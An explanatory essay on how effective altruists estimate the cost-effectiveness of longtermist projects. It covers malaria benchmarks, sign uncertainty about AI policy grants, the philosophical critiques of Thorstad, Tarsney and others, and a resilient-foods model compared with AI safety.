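# Cost-effectiveness analysis of longtermist projects in effective altruism, and uncertainty about whether AI interventions help or harm

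## The dispute and the calculation behind it

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and working time do the most good. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine critical of the movement, effective altruists argue that most of the about $2.3 trillion people give each year in money and labour is wasted, because givers follow fads and feelings instead of deciding what good they want, measuring it and funding whatever produces the most of it. The movement compares projects mainly through cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a project does per unit of money.

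Cost-effectiveness analysis suits problems such as malaria, where researchers can count deaths. Many effective altruists have taken up longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in deciding what to do. Longtermists worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many think advanced AI is a large part of it. Nobody can count extinctions averted, so estimates in this area rely on judgement much more than malaria estimates do.

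In September 2021, Linchuan Zhang posted *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. Zhang (2021) observed that when effective altruist organisations analyse their own work, the results "rarely if ever turn up negative", and suspected that people were finding the answers they hoped for. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments that his experience had been different. Every time he looked into the case for funding an AI-related project on longtermist grounds, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He ended up funding almost entirely what he called "meta" things, giving research and talent pipelines as examples. Such work produces knowledge, people or institutions for later use instead of acting on the problem directly.

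Another reader asked Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, how these projects were likely to backfire, and whether Open Philanthropy had also estimated the effect of its meta-level grants on AI risk. Someone else guessed that most people working on AI governance were more optimistic about AI projects than Muehlhauser was. Several readers wanted to see the calculations, since the samples Open Philanthropy had published came from its global health work. Muehlhauser has described his team as the AI governance and policy team, so his remark probably reflects policy proposals more than technical research.

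Much of the money for this work passed through his employer, Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It started funding AI safety in 2015. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and it reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

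### A life for $3,000

The calculation is most solid for health programmes. GiveWell (2024), for example, calculated what $3,000 buys when given to Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives young children in Nigeria monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the rainy season, when malaria spreads fastest.

| Step | Result | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly courses delivered | 2,189 | About $1.37 per course |
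| Children under five covered for a whole season | 498 | An average of 4.4 courses per child |
| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine | 4.1 | Nigerian death rates, counting older children too, because treating the young slows transmission |
| Deaths that would fall in the high season | 2.9 | A rough estimate that 70% of deaths come in those months |
| Deaths averted | 1.3 | A 46% reduction, based on academic studies |
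| Deaths averted after other funders react | 1.0 | Some other donors move money elsewhere when this donation arrives |

Covering one child for a season costs about $6, but saving one life costs about $3,000, because nearly all of the 498 children would have survived anyway. The estimate multiplies its inputs together, so if the true reduction in deaths were 23% instead of 46%, the last line would halve and saving a life would cost about $6,000. The final row adjusts for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the donation. This adjustment alone removes about a quarter of the benefit.

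The answer, one life, is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A particular $3,000 might save two children or none. The same arithmetic gives more than 2,000 lives for the $6.4 million grant from which GiveWell took the example, and at that scale good and bad luck largely cancel out.

### Adding harm to the sum

Nothing in the table can push the result below zero. A project that might do damage needs a further term:

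*expected value per dollar = (p × B − q × H) ÷ C*

Here *p* is the chance that the project does good, *B* is the size of that good, *q* is the chance that it does harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost. With the remaining probability, the project changes nothing.

Malaria medicine has a harm term too, since wide use of a drug can breed resistance to it. GiveWell (2017) handles such effects by adjusting the total up or down by a rough percentage, when other evidence has already established that the total is positive. For a project in AI policy, the harm term may be as large as the benefit term, in which case a small change to either could determine whether the total is positive or negative.

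A hypothetical project has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 51 minus 49, or 2 units. An analyst who ignored the possible harm would report 51 units, about 25 times too much. If the possible harm were 105 units instead of 100, the expected value would fall to −0.45. A 5% change in one input, far smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate of this kind, is enough to make the project harmful in expectation.

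A project's cost does not affect that reversal, because the sign is positive whenever *p × B* exceeds *q × H*. A sceptical funder who takes the common precaution of cutting every estimate by 90% will rank projects more soberly, but this does not help here because it leaves every positive estimate positive.

Muehlhauser's phrase "nearly as likely" compares the probabilities *p* and *q*, but not the sizes of the good and the harm, *B* and *H*. If the possible good were ten times the possible harm, a project with 51–49 odds would be an excellent one to fund. With 1,000 units of good against 100 of harm, its expected value would be 461. Nearly even odds give an expected value near zero only if the good and the harm are of similar size. That is often a fair assumption for existential risk, since the benefit and the harm are both shifts in the probability of the same catastrophe, one down and one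 up. But someone who rejects that assumption could accept his odds and still reject his conclusion about what to fund.

Longtermism raises the stakes for both good and harm. If the good and the harm in the invented project are multiplied by a billion, its expected value becomes two billion units, so a donor who trusts the estimates of a 51% chance of good and a 49% chance of harm should fund it. A donor who cannot tell whether the odds are 51–49 or 49–51 faces sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a project's effect, if it has one, is good or bad. The larger stakes give that donor no reason to fund the project, because they increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

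### Wrong size, upward bias, unknown sign

Critics of these estimates tend to conflate three problems that call for different evidence. An estimate can be too high or too low, the process that produced it can be biased upward, or nobody may know whether the project helps or harms.

Large errors are common even where the data are good. GiveWell relied on figures from a standard reference work on disease control until 2011, when it examined one closely and found it off by a factor of about 100. More recently, it has begun reviewing its own past grants. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two in Nigeria. The first, of $17 million, went to New Incentives, which pays caregivers small sums for bringing children to be vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the grant to avert about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, chiefly because enrolling a child cost about $20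 instead of the $40 it had assumed. The second paid for vitamin A supplements through Helen Keller Intl. GiveWell lowered its estimate for the first two years of spending from 2,200 deaths averted to about 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than it had thought and more would have received supplements without the campaign.

So one estimate was too low by nearly half and the other was too high by a factor of almost five. The revised figures are also estimates, but they use better data on costs, coverage and disease. Both estimates stayed positive after the revision, so a donor who relied on the original numbers would have misjudged which grant was better but would have done good with either.

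A second model can also help check the size of an estimate. When Coefficient Giving ran GiveWell's grants through its own framework in 2025, its figures were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. The two sets of figures are close, but models that draw on the same trials can produce similar results and share a mistake.

Upward bias is harder to see because it does not show in any single estimate. Each input may be defensible even if they all err slightly in the same direction. Detecting it requires checking whether careful re-examination of many estimates lowers them more often than it raises them, since random error should move them both ways. GiveWell does reasonably well on this test so far. One lookback raised its estimate and another lowered it. For a third grant, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell found the result about as cost-effective as it had first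 estimated. It also made an error against its own interest. Twelve days after publishing the New Incentives review, it discovered that it had understated the programme's effect by roughly half, and raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all $120 million of its funding from about 27,000 to about 45,000. This evidence is limited to three grants, which GiveWell reviewed itself.

Choosing projects by their estimated value can bias the estimates for funded projects upward, even if every analyst avoids wishful thinking. Suppose a funder has a hundred honest but noisy estimates and funds the five projects with the highest. Those projects will have ranked highest partly on merit and partly because errors happened to raise their estimates, so on average they will do worse than estimated.

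Neither kind of check helps much when the sign of an effect is unknown. With the malaria medicine, trials compared treated children with untreated ones, so the direction of the effect was known before anyone argued about its size. No one can run such a trial on human extinction, which can happen at most once. If it does not happen, no one can tell whether a given grant helped, did nothing, or made extinction more likely. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a post on the same forum, says that people in global health who care about near-term welfare also face uncertainty, but much less of it, especially about the sign.

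Evidence about mechanisms can help show whether an intervention's net effect is positive or negative. A rule that confines advanced AI to a few licensed companies might keep it from terrorists, but it might also give those companies, or the government that licenses them, a dangerous amount of power. A better estimate of the first effect does not settle whether the rule helps or harms if nobody has estimated the second. It would help to know how often comparable rules have misfired, whether informed people who disagree about other things agree on the direction of the effect, and whether the total changes sign as the inputs vary across the range that reasonable analysts would accept. If it does, a donor can learn very little from the central estimate, whatever its value.

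### How both sides of the exchange could be right

Zhang and Muehlhauser were describing different analyses. Zhang had in mind organisations that assess their own work, often after the fact, with staff whose jobs and self-respect depend on the answer. Muehlhauser had in mind a funder privately reviewing other people's proposals before funding them, where the investigator had little to lose by turning one down. The spread of results probably differs between the two settings.

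Zhang and Muehlhauser also meant different things by "negative". Zhang explained that it meant an organisation's work was not worth the money or staff time, while Muehlhauser's "net-negative" meant worse than doing nothing. Many projects are negative only in Zhang's sense, because they do some good but less than the same money would do elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the funder's bar for global health grants at a year of healthy life for every $100, so a programme that needs $500 for the same year would help people but not qualify. Muehlhauser made the same distinction in later comments on AI groups, where he wrote that some could spend more money in net-positive ways without clearing the funder's bar. An organisation that reports a positive result for its own work has usually shown at most that the work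 is better than doing nothing, but donors need to know whether it clears the bar.

The two observations may be connected. If a funder drops doubtful AI projects before anyone writes up an estimate for them, the published estimates will look uniformly good. Outsiders would then see the pattern that made Zhang suspicious, while the insider would remember rejected proposals for which it was unclear whether they would help or harm. The published estimates could still be biased, since wishful thinking and selection can operate together and look much alike from outside.

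There is little written record of cost-effectiveness calculations for AI. In 2021 Zhang thought that effective altruists had largely given up explicit calculation outside global health, and Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, still did a great deal of it internally. The organisation's 2025 account falls somewhere between the two. When the goal is something like reducing the chance of global catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another, though it still values rough estimates for sharpening its judgement. A ranking can show that one grant looks better than another, but it can't show that either is better than doing nothing unless someone has separately established whether the grants help or harm.

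Muehlhauser's remark did not mean that all direct work on AI is as likely to harm as to help. In a later comment he listed what he considered arguably concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips, AI companies' safety policies, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and some technical research. Most of that is direct work, and someone had to judge it more likely to help than to harm before the results were known.

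## The standard calculation for reducing extinction risk

Longtermists usually defend work on extinction risk with a short calculation. They estimate how many people will live in the future if humanity survives, multiply that number by the amount a project lowers the probability of extinction, and divide by the project's cost:

*lives saved per dollar = (N × Δp) ÷ C*

Here *N* is the number of future lives, *Δp* is the reduction in the probability of extinction and *C* is the cost. Most of the lives counted as saved belong to people who would otherwise never be born. The calculation therefore assumes that a good life has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists. Many philosophers deny this, but the critics in this section mostly grant it and dispute the numbers.

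### Lives multiplied by probability

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, started with a case he considered conservative, in which Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves a hundred million lives in expectation.

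Bostrom's larger estimate, which goes back to his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, allows for minds that run on computers and spread through space. It puts the future at no fewer than 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and assumed that risk fell by only one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He still valued the result at 10²⁰ lives, though his inputs multiply to 10³⁰. The error, a factor of ten billion, doesn't affect his argument, because either number is far larger than anything a health charity could offer.

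Bostrom's calculations leave out cost, so a donor can't use them to choose between projects. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) included cost. They compared several ways of reducing existential risk with malaria nets, which they assumed save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They used three values of *N*, the expected number of future lives. The main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for small chances that humanity settles space or creates digital minds, and the low estimate, 10¹⁸, gives such futures far less weight. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, counts only life on Earth, assuming ten billion lives per century for a million years.

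| What $100 buys | Lives, if N is 10²⁴ | Lives, if N is 10¹⁸ | Lives, if N is 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid tracking by NASA | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets, counting only near-term effects | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

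The asteroid figures have the most evidence behind them. Astronomers estimate about a one in 150 million chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century. Finding all such asteroids would cost at most another $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that an impact of this size has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth.

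For AI, they wrote that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They took the chance of an AI catastrophe this century to be at least 0.1%, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and assumed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. On these figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The row with the largest numbers therefore rests on the weakest data, and every figure in it is proportional to the assumed 1%, which nobody has measured.

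Of the options a donor can still fund, AI is also the only one that beats malaria nets in all three columns. Greaves and MacAskill worked out which assumptions would make AI do worse than nets. If *N* were 10¹⁴, the risk of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives. They thought it unreasonable to hold all three assumptions at once, though they admitted that others disagree.

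### What happens after this century

The calculation treats the future as a prize of fixed size, which humanity collects by getting through the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asked what happens if the danger never goes away. He began with a model from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, in which every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth

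*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r*

The right-hand side is the product of two quantities. One is the chance of surviving this century, *1 − r*. The other is *v ÷ r*, the expected value of this century and all later ones for a humanity that does survive it. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it from *r* to *(1 − f)r*, so the chance of survival rises by *f × r*. The gain is

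*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

The level of risk cancels out because, when risk is high, a given fractional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect a shorter future. Suppose *f* is 1%. If the risk is 20% per century, the project adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect five centuries, so it gains a hundredth of a century. If the risk is 1% per century, the project adds 0.01 percentage points and survivors can expect a hundred centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century's worth of value.

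In this model, a cut measured in percentage points is worth even less when risk is high and lasting, because lowering the risk by an absolute amount *d* gains *d × v ÷ r*. Yet pessimists about human survival often take their pessimism as a reason to spend more on reducing the risk.

Greaves and MacAskill's own AI assumptions show how much this matters. On those assumptions, $100 reduces extinction risk by one in a trillion. If each century has ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk, the model puts the expected future at 50 billion lives, so $100 saves 0.05 lives instead of a trillion. That is still twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets would save. Thorstad's result means the advantage is no longer astronomical, and the comparison with malaria nets depends on whether $1 billion really prevents 1% of AI catastrophes.

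Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing extinction risk, but by less than one might expect. Thorstad calculated the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If value grows in proportion to time, the gain is half a century at today's value. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 centuries, and with the cube it is 60.5. If value stays constant, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century.

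A project that reduces extinction risk is worth far more if risk is high now and then drops. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a high-risk period the time of perils. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and that humanity, if it survives, reaches a safe future worth a million centuries. A project with an *f* of 1% again adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival now secures the whole safe future. The expected gain is 0.002 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 centuries, compared with 0.01 centuries in the constant-risk model.

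A gain of that size requires later risk to fall to about one in a million per century, because otherwise the safe future would not last long enough. It also requires the dangerous period to be short. If the 20% risk lasted ten centuries instead of one, the 2,000 would fall to about 270. If it lasted fifty, the figure would fall to less than 0.05, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety, whatever happened in this century.

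Thorstad doubted the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic growth model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety. In that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but not obviously against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Thorstad left aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks, which is a large omission for a donor to AI projects.

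Longtermists have a strong reply that doesn't require certainty about the drop in risk. Greaves and MacAskill point out that when possible futures differ by many orders of magnitude, the largest one tends to determine the average. A donor who gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 1% chance should still expect a gain of about 20 centuries, 2,000 times the constant-risk figure. The possibility becomes negligible only if its probability is well below five in a million. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but they don't come close to justifying that much confidence against it.

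### Lower estimates of the number of future lives

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied similar corrections to published estimates. He argued that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is larger than it looks. Bostrom multiplied it by all the lives that could be lived over a billion years, so it must be a reduction in the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must stay below about two in a million. People alive today can influence the risk in their own century, but it's hard to see how they could keep the risk that low for the next ten million centuries.

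Thorstad also examined pandemic spending, for which cost estimates existed. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that $250 billion could cut the risk of extinction from disease by 1%, and one of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the money reduced risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. If the overall risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, that last range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000, still well above the roughly $100 per year of life that the best global health programmes cost.

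His third correction is to count the people likely to be born rather than the number the planet could support. Women now have about 2.3 children each, and the number is falling. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live. At 30 billion, Greaves and MacAskill's AI assumptions give 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as malaria nets. But this projection assumes that family sizes stay the same until humanity dies out, and it excludes digital minds, whose numbers would not depend on how many children people want.

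### Whether only extinction lasts

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept the large values of *N* but question the assumption that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. The usual argument relies on this assumption to give extinction special importance, since it implies that only extinction has permanent effects on population. Alexandrie and Eden tested the assumption using three models of why people have children.

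| Model | What decides family size | Long-run result if half of humanity dies |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Natural resources, which limit how many children people can afford | Survivors have more to share, and population returns to its old level |
| Social determinants | Customs about the ideal family | Population stays about half as large |
| Barro–Becker | Income, and the working time that children take up | Population may end up even smaller than half |

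The Barro–Becker model, a standard tool for studying modern birth rates, gives the most surprising result. When workers become scarce, wages rise, which lets people afford more children but also makes time away from work more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, population partly recovers from shocks that kill less than about 13% of people, while the losses from larger shocks grow over time. They warned readers to conclude only that such disasters are possible.

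If a war killed half of the world's people and destroyed half of its capital, wages and family size would not change, so the population would stay halved. By the same reasoning, Alexandrie and Eden argue, a donor who saves a life with malaria nets and also adds one person's share of capital to the region should raise the population permanently. They put the cost at about $45,000, with $5,000 to save the life and $40,000 for the capital. A $100 donation would therefore save about 0.0022 lives. Dividing that by today's eight billion people and multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives 275 billion lives.

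This is about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden did not compare it with the AI figure of one trillion, which is nearly four times theirs. They called their calculation an illustration because it depends on the Barro–Becker model holding forever.

Greaves and MacAskill reached numbers like 10²⁴ by supposing that humanity might fill the solar system or the galaxy to capacity. In such a future, resources limit population, as in the Malthusian model, so one extra person today makes no lasting difference. Alexandrie and Eden conceded that the usual argument does better if resource limits return. Their objection is stronger against someone who expects a long future of modest size on Earth. Even then, it raises the value of other things, including the malaria nets that longtermists use as their point of comparison, without lowering the value of preventing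 extinction.

### Effects that fade

A donor might also worry that whatever good a project does will wash out long before most future people are born. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built this worry into a comparison between two ways of spending $1 million. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity will survive the next thousand years. After that, every year carries a constant probability *r* of some event, such as a later extinction, that cancels the difference the project made. The expected value of the second option is

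*p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt*

where *p* is the added probability of survival, *V(t)* is the value of civilisation at time *t*, and the last term is the chance that the effect has lasted until then. If humanity stays on Earth and *V* is constant, the integral is simply *V ÷ r*, much as in Thorstad's model. If humanity spreads through space in all directions, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. The value from settlement then rises with roughly the fourth power of how long the effect lasts, so that an effect lasting ten times as long is worth about ten thousand times as much.

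In Thorstad's restatement of the space model, settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and each star adds 5% of Earth's present value. The longtermist option is then better if the annual risk *r* is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% per century. Thorstad thought this pace of settlement unrealistic, since people have little reason to leave a new planet until it is crowded. He allowed a thousand years to fill each planet before settlers moved on to a star five light years away. With this delay, the longtermist option is better only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the near-term option is 500 times better.

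According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to longtermism about how easily money can reduce risk, how fast people can travel between stars, and how many future lives there will be and how good they will be. Assuming that *r* is constant is also unfavorable, because it rules out a time of perils. If the longtermist option narrowly fails Tarsney's test, a donor therefore has some reason to think it would pass under less pessimistic assumptions.

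Tarsney's conclusion was mixed, as it had been in an earlier draft (2020). The case for longtermism looks robust to someone who maximises expected value, but on some plausible views it depends heavily on minute probabilities of enormous payoffs. Longtermists have also become more careful about how much the argument proves. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true. Greaves and MacAskill's paper reappeared as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

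### Fanaticism

Many people who accept expected value reasoning in ordinary cases object when a tiny probability of a vast payoff determines the answer. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it requires an agent to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe choice, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

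That near-certain loss is the main argument against fanaticism. An agent who accepts such gambles can spend a lifetime passing up real rescues without ever seeing a benefit. The agent is also easy to exploit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet, and can always raise the promise until it outweighs the victim's doubts. The choice then depends on the numbers with the least evidence behind them, since nobody can tell from experience whether a probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

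The main argument for accepting fanaticism comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose the first option saves a thousand lives for sure, and each later option is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before but saves twice as many people if it does. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of success is down to one in a trillion. Someone who accepts each step, and who thinks that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, must prefer the last gamble to the certain rescue.

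One way to avoid that conclusion is to reject a step in the argument and hold that no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for some slight loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases and can make the right choice depend on events in distant places that the choice cannot affect. Another way is to reject transitivity, but that also has severe problems. The argument shows that every available theory has implications that are hard to accept, but it does not show that fanaticism is true.

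Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most likely reasons their case could fail. Their second defence, which doesn't require accepting fanaticism, is that the probabilities may not be small enough to raise the problem. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and they estimate that spending $1 billion on AI gives a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This defence is weaker for a single donor, because a $10,000 gift gives only a one in ten billion chance, and few everyday precautions address anything so unlikely.

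This defence covers the probability that a project succeeds, but *N* also depends on small probabilities. It is an average over possible futures, and the figure of 10²⁴ depends on the chance that humanity settles space or creates digital minds. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people, a number so large that even a very small chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. A donor who distrusts such possibilities can use 10¹⁴ instead. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, pandemic work and the remaining asteroid work are then less cost-effective than malaria nets, while AI work is still 4,000 times more cost-effective. But 10¹⁴ also assumes that humanity lasts ten thousand centuries, so anyone who expects the risk of extinction to stay high has to use a lower number still.

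### Where a negative result could come from

The corrections in this section can reduce the estimate by more than ten orders of magnitude, and a donor who accepts enough of them should probably fund malaria nets instead. None of them can make the estimate negative, because the standard calculation has no term for harm. Thorstad argues that if longtermists overlooked three important considerations, they have probably overlooked others. Harm is plausibly one of these, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, has built a model that includes it.

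In Thorstad's formula the gain is *f × v*, which is negative if just one of the two factors is negative. If a project raises the risk of extinction, *f* is negative and the gain becomes a loss. For a project that raises this century's risk by 1% of its level, the loss is a hundredth of a century if the risk is constant, and 2,000 centuries if a safe future lies ahead.

Asteroids are an example, although they are the best-measured risk in Greaves and MacAskill's table. Thorstad reports that Ord and others oppose research into deflecting them, because miners and armies would probably use the same technology, and those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Finding asteroids may therefore reduce the risk while learning to move them increases it. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed,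 but this is a judgement that their calculation does not test.

The sign also changes if *v* is negative, meaning future centuries would contain more bad than good. Preventing extinction would then be harmful in expectation, and a larger *N* would make it more so. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some AI catastrophes would not end civilisation. A dictator or a hostile AI might rule a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts, and preventing that would be an improvement whether the future is good or bad overall. The case for projects aimed at preventing such rule therefore doesn't depend on *v*, but these projects still have to make it less likely.

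Bostrom considered whether an intervention might raise or lower existential risk, but only for ordinary charity. He wrote that saving a billion lives would also change the total amount of existential risk, and that this indirect effect, "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. The question does not arise in his calculation for work on existential risk, which assumes a reduction in risk and estimates its value. But a donor choosing a project first needs to know whether it reduces the risk at all.

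## Estimates for named projects and the charge of bias

The standard calculation values a whole field, such as AI safety, but donors have to choose between particular projects. Few longtermist groups have published estimates for theirs. One that has is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano blocked the sun. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared this work with AI safety and concluded that the next dollar almost certainly does more good if it goes to resilient foods. By then, people had cited an earlier version of their model as an example in an argument about whether effective altruists' estimates favour the people who make them.

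### Resilient foods against AI safety

Resilient foods are foods people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The world stores about half a year's food. By one estimate, if smoke blocked the sun for five years, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die.

The model covers two disasters: a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and a sudden loss of about 10% of the world's harvest, for example from a regional war or extreme weather. For each, the benefit of being prepared for one year is

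*chance of the disaster × share of humanity's future value lost × share of that loss prevented*

Multiplying this figure by the number of years the preparation stays useful gives the total benefit, and dividing that total by the cost gives the benefit per dollar. Every input is a range, so a computer draws 32,000 combinations of values and calculates the result for each. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version, relying partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose them for the other.

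| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Future value lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a 10% harvest loss, per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Future value lost after it | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | About 75 |
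| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |

In the survey version, being prepared for nuclear war for a year preserves about 0.08% of the future's value (0.006 × 0.42 × 0.30), and being prepared for harvest losses preserves about 0.12%. In Sandberg's version, the total for both is about 0.008%, nearly all of it from nuclear war. Their estimates of how much a bad harvest would damage the long-term future differ by a factor of more than 400.

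For AI safety, both versions use the same figures, adapted from an earlier model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project. They put the loss of future value from an AI catastrophe at about 5%. They also assume that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. In both, each person who joins now adds 2.3 researchers in the long run, counting those who follow, and costs $6 million over a career. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the value of further AI safety funding at the point where the field had already received $3 billion, when each additional dollar is less useful.

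| Money for resilient foods | Cost-effectiveness as a multiple of AI safety (survey, Sandberg) | Confidence that food is better (survey, Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400, 100 | 98%, 99% |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20, 10 | 92%, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6, 4 | 84%, 93% |

The multiples fall as spending rises because the cheapest and most useful steps come first, such as making sure that governments know these foods exist. Sandberg's version gives smaller multiples but higher confidence because its inputs have narrower ranges. A confidence of 98% means that food did better in 98% of the computer's draws, so its reliability depends on the ranges used for those draws.

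Some of those ranges rest on little evidence, since only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey answered it. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that replies from people affiliated with ALLFED probably favoured resilient foods. They also tested how many inputs they had to move to the pessimistic end of their ranges before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar, and found that it took three in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But they did not vary the AI figures, so the test could not reveal an error in them, and such an error would affect both versions.

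The model includes a small deduction for harm, because governments might keep more weapons if they knew that their people could survive a nuclear winter. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this effect from the Cold War, when research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold. Arsenals shrank by about 20%, which they thought reduced the potential damage by about 10%. From this they calculated that a food plan would lose roughly 1% of its benefit. The survey version uses 4% to allow for error.

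A deduction of that size can't make the total negative. The paper leaves out the possibility that either kind of work does more harm than good, calling this a "defensible simplification" on the grounds that there is no obvious reason why one would be more exposed to it than the other. If harm cancelled half the benefit of both, the comparison would stay the same. But if AI safety work had an expected value close to zero, food work could be a million times as cost-effective without being especially good. Someone who shares Muehlhauser's doubts about AI projects in particular has no reason to assume that the two are equally exposed.

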